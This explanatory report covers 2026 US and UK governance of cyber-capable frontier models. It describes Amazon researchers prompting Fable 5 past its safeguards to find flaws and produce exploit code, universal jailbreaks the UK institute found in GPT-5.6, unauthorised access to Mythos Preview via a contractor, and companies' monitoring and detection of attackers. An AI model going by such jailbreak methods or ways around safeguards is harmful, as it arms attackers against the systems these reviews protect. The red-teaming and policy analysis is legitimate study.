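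At the lowest level, individuals confirm their identity through a largely automated check, and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added higher tiers for people willing to give more evidence that they work in cyber defence. The top tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this broad access with Anthropic's much shorter list of organisations.

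OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the August version of the programme, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level blocks that ordinary users face. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separately trained model for finding and testing exploits. Applicants must verify their identity, make legal statements about their work and keep to approved uses. OpenAI monitors their activity. From 1 September, individual users also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. The original terms still prohibited approved users from creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

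OpenAI compared the tiers on requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, Sol under Daybreak Blue 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent. Removing the outer blocks made almost no difference because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train another model to serve defenders who needed this kind of help, so its top tier is less like Anthropic's single model with two sets of safeguards than it first appears.

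The tiers follow a principle in a general OpenAI policy document that more powerful or permissive capabilities need stronger vetting and monitoring. The Next Web notes, however, that the company's formal rules have a gap, because its written policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers what a model can do but not who may use it. GPT-5.6-Cyber is rated "High" under the framework, below the top level, "Critical". Even careful vetting mostly establishes who someone is and where they work, and is a weaker guide to what they will do later or who else can use their computer.

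### What Amazon's researchers found

The first well-known test of Fable 5's safeguards after launch came within three days. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner through its cloud business, prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. CyberScoop reports that the finding alarmed the Trump administration, which responded with export controls. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.

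Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed very little. The company gave the same problems to other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had bypassed blocks in the safety margin, where the classifiers stop routine defensive work as a precaution, and had not given access to the abilities that set Fable 5 apart.

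The comparison is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what someone else could have obtained by using the same technique on a harder target, since the researchers may have stopped once they had shown that the bypass worked. Anthropic also did not explain how closely it guided the weaker models, and a flaw is easier to find after someone has pointed to the right part of the code. The company had a strong commercial interest in a reassuring answer because Fable 5 stayed offline while it investigated.

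Anthropic's later conduct does fit its account. In September it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was most of what the Amazon bypass had achieved, and continued to block exploits. If the company had privately believed that looking for vulnerabilities was dangerous, it would have been odd to offer this to everyone three months later.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* notes that more harmless requests were also blocked during ordinary coding and debugging. The fix therefore worked partly by blocking a wider range of requests, and the 99 per cent figure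 applies to one known technique, not to others.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was reporting on its own safeguards and gave no numbers. The assessment also covers the original safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed, so the researchers evidently did not think that one bypass made a system weak.

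### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria, and the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

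Capability gain, the most important criterion, measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets CJS-0, whatever its other features. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding belongs at CJS-0, because weaker models that anyone could use gave the same results.

The other three criteria matter only if that evidence is incomplete. Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. Amazon's worked on more than one vulnerability, so it would score above zero, but nobody has shown that it worked for a wide range of offensive tasks. Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A single exploit demonstration suggests that this was possible, though there is no public account of how much effort it took. Discoverability measures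 how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores low, but the speed of Amazon's discovery suggests that other skilled teams could have found it too. Even a modest score on capability gain would therefore have raised the overall rating well above zero.

A jailbreak's severity therefore depends heavily on what counts as already available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. If the same jailbreak led the model to do the same thing today, it would score CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

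This is a sensible way to measure the extra harm from one bypass, but it causes a problem when several companies use it. Each can excuse a leak of some ability by pointing to competitors' models that already offer it. As all the models improve, the amount of help that counts as nothing new rises, and no company's score reflects the increase. The draft also leaves open who does the scoring. A developer cannot lower a score once it has been calculated, but one that assesses its own product can still judge the capability gain leniently when calculating it.

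### When approved access leaks

An attacker who can borrow an approved account does not need a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location, helped by knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to the day of the Glasswing announcement and says the group communicated through a private Discord channel.

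Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Neither account suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the group reportedly still had access 16 days after the launch, and the case became public through journalists. During that period, Anthropic's main restriction, a short list of carefully chosen organisations, failed to keep out a handful of curious people that included one insider.

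The incident involved Mythos Preview, but the lesson applies more strongly to selective exposure. Someone who steals an ordinary Fable 5 account still has to defeat the classifiers, while someone who steals a Mythos 5 account gets a model whose cybersecurity blocks Anthropic has already removed. Programmes with thousands of approved users also have many more accounts to protect than Glasswing did. Hardware keys help against stolen passwords, but they don't stop a contractor from misusing their own login, because the contractor has the key.

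### How much protection an imperfect safeguard gives

Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Critics can conclude that selective exposure only delays the release of a dangerous capability to anyone who tries hard enough. The company replies that most bypasses are narrow and give attackers little they could not get elsewhere, as in the Amazon case. It had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. In September, it used the new scale to report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

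The reply works well against narrow bypasses, but OpenAI's experience shows that researchers can find broad ones too. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs after each. In every round up to launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

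The testers had advantages that criminals lack. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its monitoring model, and whether each attempt had triggered a classifier. An outsider has to guess all this and risks losing the account with every failed attempt, but can keep trying for months. With this access, the institute's small expert team kept finding openings that OpenAI had not closed after running 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks.

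The premise that restrictions keep the capability from people who would misuse it is false if it means all of them, but much better supported if it means most of them most of the time. OpenAI's safeguards are meant partly to stop individuals and small groups with moderate skill and little money who attack many poorly protected targets at once. Frequent blocks and account closures are likely to work best against these attackers, and less well against a state agency, which can employ people as able as the institute's testers. Since the argument compares expected harm, stopping the larger, less skilled group still matters a good deal, even if the most dangerous attackers get through.

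Both companies rely on detecting attackers who get past their safeguards. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that it can detect and stop the attack before anyone uses it at scale, and it introduced the 30-day record of traffic for this purpose. Business customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a replacement in which large customers store the data on their own cloud systems and by default do any human review themselves. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retained, so Anthropic has no stored conversations to search if an attack through one of those accounts gets past the classifiers.

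## Government review before release

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute both tested frontier models' safeguards in 2026, but neither has the legal power to stop a launch. The term "pre-release review" can refer to this kind of testing or to much weaker or stronger arrangements. These arrangements differ in what the reviewer receives, what it may decide, and what happens after a bad result.

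| Arrangement | What the reviewer receives | What it may decide | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Information about a model, such as the developer's own test results | Nothing about the release | The developer may go ahead, and faces penalties only for failing to report |
| Testing | The model itself, sometimes without its safeguards | What to test and what to conclude | The developer learns of the problem and chooses what to do |
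| Advice | Test results or documents, and sometimes the model | What to recommend | The developer may reject the recommendation |
| Approval | Enough evidence to judge a particular model | Whether that model may go on sale | The developer must fix the model or withhold it |
| Licensing | Evidence about the developer and its practices | Who may build or release such models, and on what terms | The authority can refuse or withdraw the licence, which may affect later models too |

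If a tester finds, a week before launch, that a model can break into hospital networks without help, the tester can only tell the developer, which would probably delay the launch out of caution or fear of bad publicity. An authority that must approve releases can block the launch even if the developer wants to go ahead. But it can also hold back a harmless model for months because its staff are slow or mistaken.

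### From public promises to testing agreements

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for security risks before release, partly with independent experts. Eight more companies made similar promises that September. The commitments gave no government body access to the models.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which legally required developers of the largest models to notify the government of their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he rescinded.

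Governments began testing models themselves through new institutes. Britain set up its institute after hosting the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and the US created one soon afterwards within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the first of their kind. The institute was to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. The British government signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025.

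The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. Five companies then had agreements, but Meta did not.

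Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Reviewers can use these versions to learn what someone who stole the weights or had a very good jailbreak could get from the model. To judge whether the safeguards matter, they need to compare those results with tests of the finished product, which show what an ordinary customer could get.

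The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The administration did not disclose the text of the agreements or how it would respond to a bad result. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking releases but that their reviews could affect when and how models reached the public. The agreements therefore appear to provide for testing and perhaps some advice.

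### Executive Order 14409

The White House was considering a stronger measure that May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions reports of a possible order on cybersecurity and the "pre-clearance" of new models, which would have been a form of approval. The White House planned a signing that month but abandoned it. By the time Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the period for government access had been cut from 90 days to 30, and the order explicitly disclaimed pre-clearance.

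Officials were apparently still discussing the legal basis late in the process. A government list of withheld records includes a seven-page draft, dated 24 May, in which the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel discussed legal authority. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose new duties on private companies only if existing law gives the president that power, so a voluntary scheme was legally much safer.

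The shorter period also suits how quickly companies now release models. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks apart. If Google had continued at that rate with a 90-day review before each release, about three models would have been waiting at any time. But a shorter review leaves less time for slow work, such as checking whether a model can carry out a long attack on a defended network.

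Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review process. The NSA is the intelligence agency responsible for electronic spying and for protecting the government's most sensitive networks.

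The process starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also set a threshold on the benchmark, and a model that passes the threshold can become a "covered frontier model". The agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI could still examine such a model under its separate agreements.

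The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development, but the order does not require it to ask. The order gives companies no right to challenge the decision in court.

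If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order calls for rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property during this period. It sets no minimum length for the review and no standard the model must meet to pass. It also does not require the developer to wait if the government has not finished by the planned date.

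The order's wording could also cause confusion about when the 30 days fall. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 31 October. Under the order, the government could have it from 1 October, and the developer could choose any later date for the public launch. But *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a White House fact sheet that gives the government and the trusted partners up to 30 days before the public launch. On that reading, both could have the model during the same month, and the whole process could be much shorter.

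The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access to the model is meant to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, protect their systems. This goes beyond testing because the government helps decide who receives the product. A company could be formally free to launch a model and still need official agreement on its first customers. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* similarly argues that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for coordinating the discovery and repair of software flaws, turns a voluntary request into something closer to a gate.

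Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies still have their powers under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. The administration could therefore use export controls against Fable 5 later that month without contradicting the order's wording.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review it. 高 reports that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, which casts some doubt on whether the text was final.

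The review would not apply to open-weight models, according to people familiar with the policy quoted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not publish the policy's text, the test measures or a starting date. The White House also declined to disclose who had seen the document, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

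In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with some exemptions. The group sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the administration had disclosed neither the participating companies nor any legal basis.

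The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents. One record is the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is the May draft of the order, which the government identifies as the record covering its legal authority.

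The other 28 records are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners about five weeks before the framework's text was final. The government says it is withholding the partners' names partly because they come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that labs usually propose organisations they already serve and officials then clear them. If so, the process could easily miss the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that another part of the order singles out for help, because many are unlikely to be large customers of an AI lab.

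Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November, and the framework was still secret. Companies continued to submit models for government testing, as Google said it was doing when it introduced Gemini 4 Carbon.

In the meantime, the administration added other measures. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls on 30 September. On 9 October, a new presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This demand applies after an incident, while the framework applies before release.

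### Whether Britain may test too

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no reason. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that British officials feared only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

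A possible explanation emerged a month later, on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had now reversed that decision. A Reuters summary, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The evidence for both the request and its reversal therefore comes largely from one newspaper.

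The request does not fully explain what happened in September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. The request may have come after that test, or it may have concerned the order of testing, with the British allowed to have a model once American testers had seen it. OpenAI may also have declined to follow the request.

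Washington may have had a reasonable security motive. A model without safeguards can find flaws in American systems, and each additional tester adds a place it could leak from. But excluding the British institute weakens containment. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 before launch, and it publishes much of its work. If only American agencies test a model and they classify what they find, foreign governments and customers have to take the result on trust. The dispute also showed the weakness of Britain's voluntary agreements, which did not let it insist on seeing Mythos 5.1.

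### Coverage, independence and secrecy

The Congressional Research Service says in its briefing that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a new target for spies and criminals. It also questions whether agencies have the money and staff for the work, since the order relies on existing budgets.

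The exemption for open-weight models is a large gap of this kind. Nobody can recall such a model after launch, so the case for checking it beforehand is stronger than for the hosted models the framework covers. The exemption has a practical defence. Open models did not yet match the best American ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, and a voluntary American scheme has little hold over the Chinese companies that make many of them. That defence weakens as open models improve, and it never applied well to American developers of open models, which the government could have invited to take part.

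The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to how much authority the NSA's director has. The director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and outsiders lack the information to catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models skip review, while one set too low would burden harmless models. The federation also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners, because an organisation cannot tell whether it qualifies or why officials turned it down.

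The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Unlike commercial auditors, these centres do not depend on money from AI developers, which is an advantage. Their independence from the government is less clear. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and the federation recommends them partly because they already work under contract to that department. They might catch technical errors but be reluctant to challenge the agency's judgement in public.

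Some of the reasons for secrecy are strong. If the government published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, deliberately or by accident, and a foreign state could learn which abilities American agencies fear most. Attackers could use a list of trusted partners to choose whose accounts to steal. The government's stated grounds include possible "grave damage to national security" and the confidentiality of customer lists. These reasons apply less well to general procedural rules, such as when a developer should come forward, how long a review may take and whether the developer can appeal. The government could publish those rules and keep the test questions and partners' names secret, much as the federation suggests.

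Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy also affects competition by favouring the large companies that have read the rules. A smaller company whose next model might cross the threshold cannot plan for a process it has not seen, while its bigger rivals can build the review into their schedules.

The main argument for a short, light review is international competition. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned in June that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. He returned to the point when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark.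 If foreign models are that close, a long review makes American companies lose customers without preventing anyone from getting the capability.

Delay can also hurt defenders. Under the order's wording, the government sees a model before the trusted partners do, so a full 30-day review makes the partners start their repairs a month later. The delay does not slow an adversary who is building a substitute. Anthropic's researchers expected models like Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, and a month is 8 to 17 per cent of that time. The loss is smaller if agencies finish early or use the month to repair government systems. The delay is worth accepting if the review finds a danger that the developer missed, which depends on how good the tests are.

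### Where the law imposes duties

The European Union, California and China all impose legal duties, but only China's rules come close to requiring approval before launch. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model passes a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model's withdrawal, but developers do not need its permission to launch. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report on each new frontier model no later than the model itself, and tell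 the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million, but the act does not let the state veto a release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services capable of influencing opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, regulators can keep a service off the market by withholding registration. Their assessment mainly covers banned political and social content, so a model that is very good at breaking into networks could still pass.

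## When a review counts as voluntary

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and Executive Order 14409 presents its review as voluntary. Yet ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI confined a launch to about 20 customers because officials had asked it to. Three questions help to show how much choice a lab has:

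- May the lab decline the review?
- Does it suffer a penalty if it declines?
- May it release the model against the reviewer's advice?

A review scheme can be voluntary in some respects but not others. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes testing compulsory but lets developers launch without permission. A government could also let labs skip a review but deny public contracts to those that do.

Penalties are the hardest of the three to judge, because a government that restricts an uncooperative lab's model may be reacting to the model's danger or to the lab's refusal. The restriction is a penalty for declining if officials would not have restricted an equally dangerous model from a cooperative lab, and not otherwise.

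### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after it launched the models. The order was an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

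American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as one in Toronto, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Even a check at login would have missed many people. Companies build AI models into internal tools and automated agents, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, and one such tool can pass on requests from employees of many nationalities. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, the order also affected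 the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos model.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using this rule against every foreign person.

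A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model is an export at all, since the user never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought it had none. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that a foreign lab could distil the model by asking it enough questions, so that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay finds this weak because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs in machine-readable form, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from one to its source code.

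Bloomberg, rather than officials, published the letter on 16 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. By then an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

### Recklessness or overreaction

The order followed Amazon's report that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. What happened between that report and the letter is in dispute, and most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior administration official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the problem. An official familiar with the calls said the company had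 claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Several sources said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order.

A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials asked the company in their first call to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes but gave no details.

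Both sides agree that officials made a request before they issued an order. The administration's version makes the process look less voluntary than Anthropic's does. Officials in three parts of the government felt that Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply. If so, a more cooperative company would have kept a model with the same flaw online, and the order was partly a penalty for Anthropic's attitude. If Anthropic's version is right, officials mainly misjudged the danger, although a company can hardly feel free to decline a request with a 90-minute deadline.

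Anthropic publicly argued that the action was disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's evidence as verbal and limited to one narrow bypass, and objects that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It adds that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every frontier lab. This argument is strong if no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and the British institute's results on GPT-5.6 suggest that none yet can.

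The argument is not an answer to the complaint about Anthropic's conduct. A government that has just heard of a bypass and thinks the developer is being slow could reasonably want the model offline for a few days while it finds out how serious the problem is. Keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks is harder to justify if, as Anthropic reports, CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

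In the weeks before Fable 5's launch on 9 June, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The review was voluntary because Anthropic did not need anyone's approval to launch. But a voluntary review that ends without an objection does not commit the government to anything. The testing did not protect Anthropic, which three days after the launch was no longer free to sell the model.

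### How the models came back

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Nextgov reports that the list covered around 100 organisations. Fable 5 still required a licence, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

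In the meantime Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic also published four undertakings to the government:

- It will give government evaluators expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to work with them.
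- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard for testing and security.

Neither side has published anything that makes these undertakings a condition of lifting the order. Anthropic described them as a mix of new proposals and work going back nearly two years. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so officials evidently cared about it. Anthropic may well have offered much of this anyway, but it made the promises public at the end of a period when the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market. The company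 will now find it harder to decline a review of its next model.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source quoted in the article said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, and had let officials preview the model's capabilities. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was suddenly becoming stricter.

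On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline.

The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 20 partners took part and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's own announcement referred only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But Altman wrote in a memo to staff, reported by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a procedure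 in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.

In the government's index of its withheld records, the earliest message clearing partners is dated the day before the preview, which fits the stronger description. The message could instead be about Mythos 5, since officials were approving users for that model the same week. Either way, officials were deciding on individual customers.

OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It accepted the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The company presented its participation as voluntary, but if it had felt entirely free to launch, it could have offered broader availability that same day. OpenAI evidently expected that going ahead without the government's agreement would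 delay it more than waiting would.

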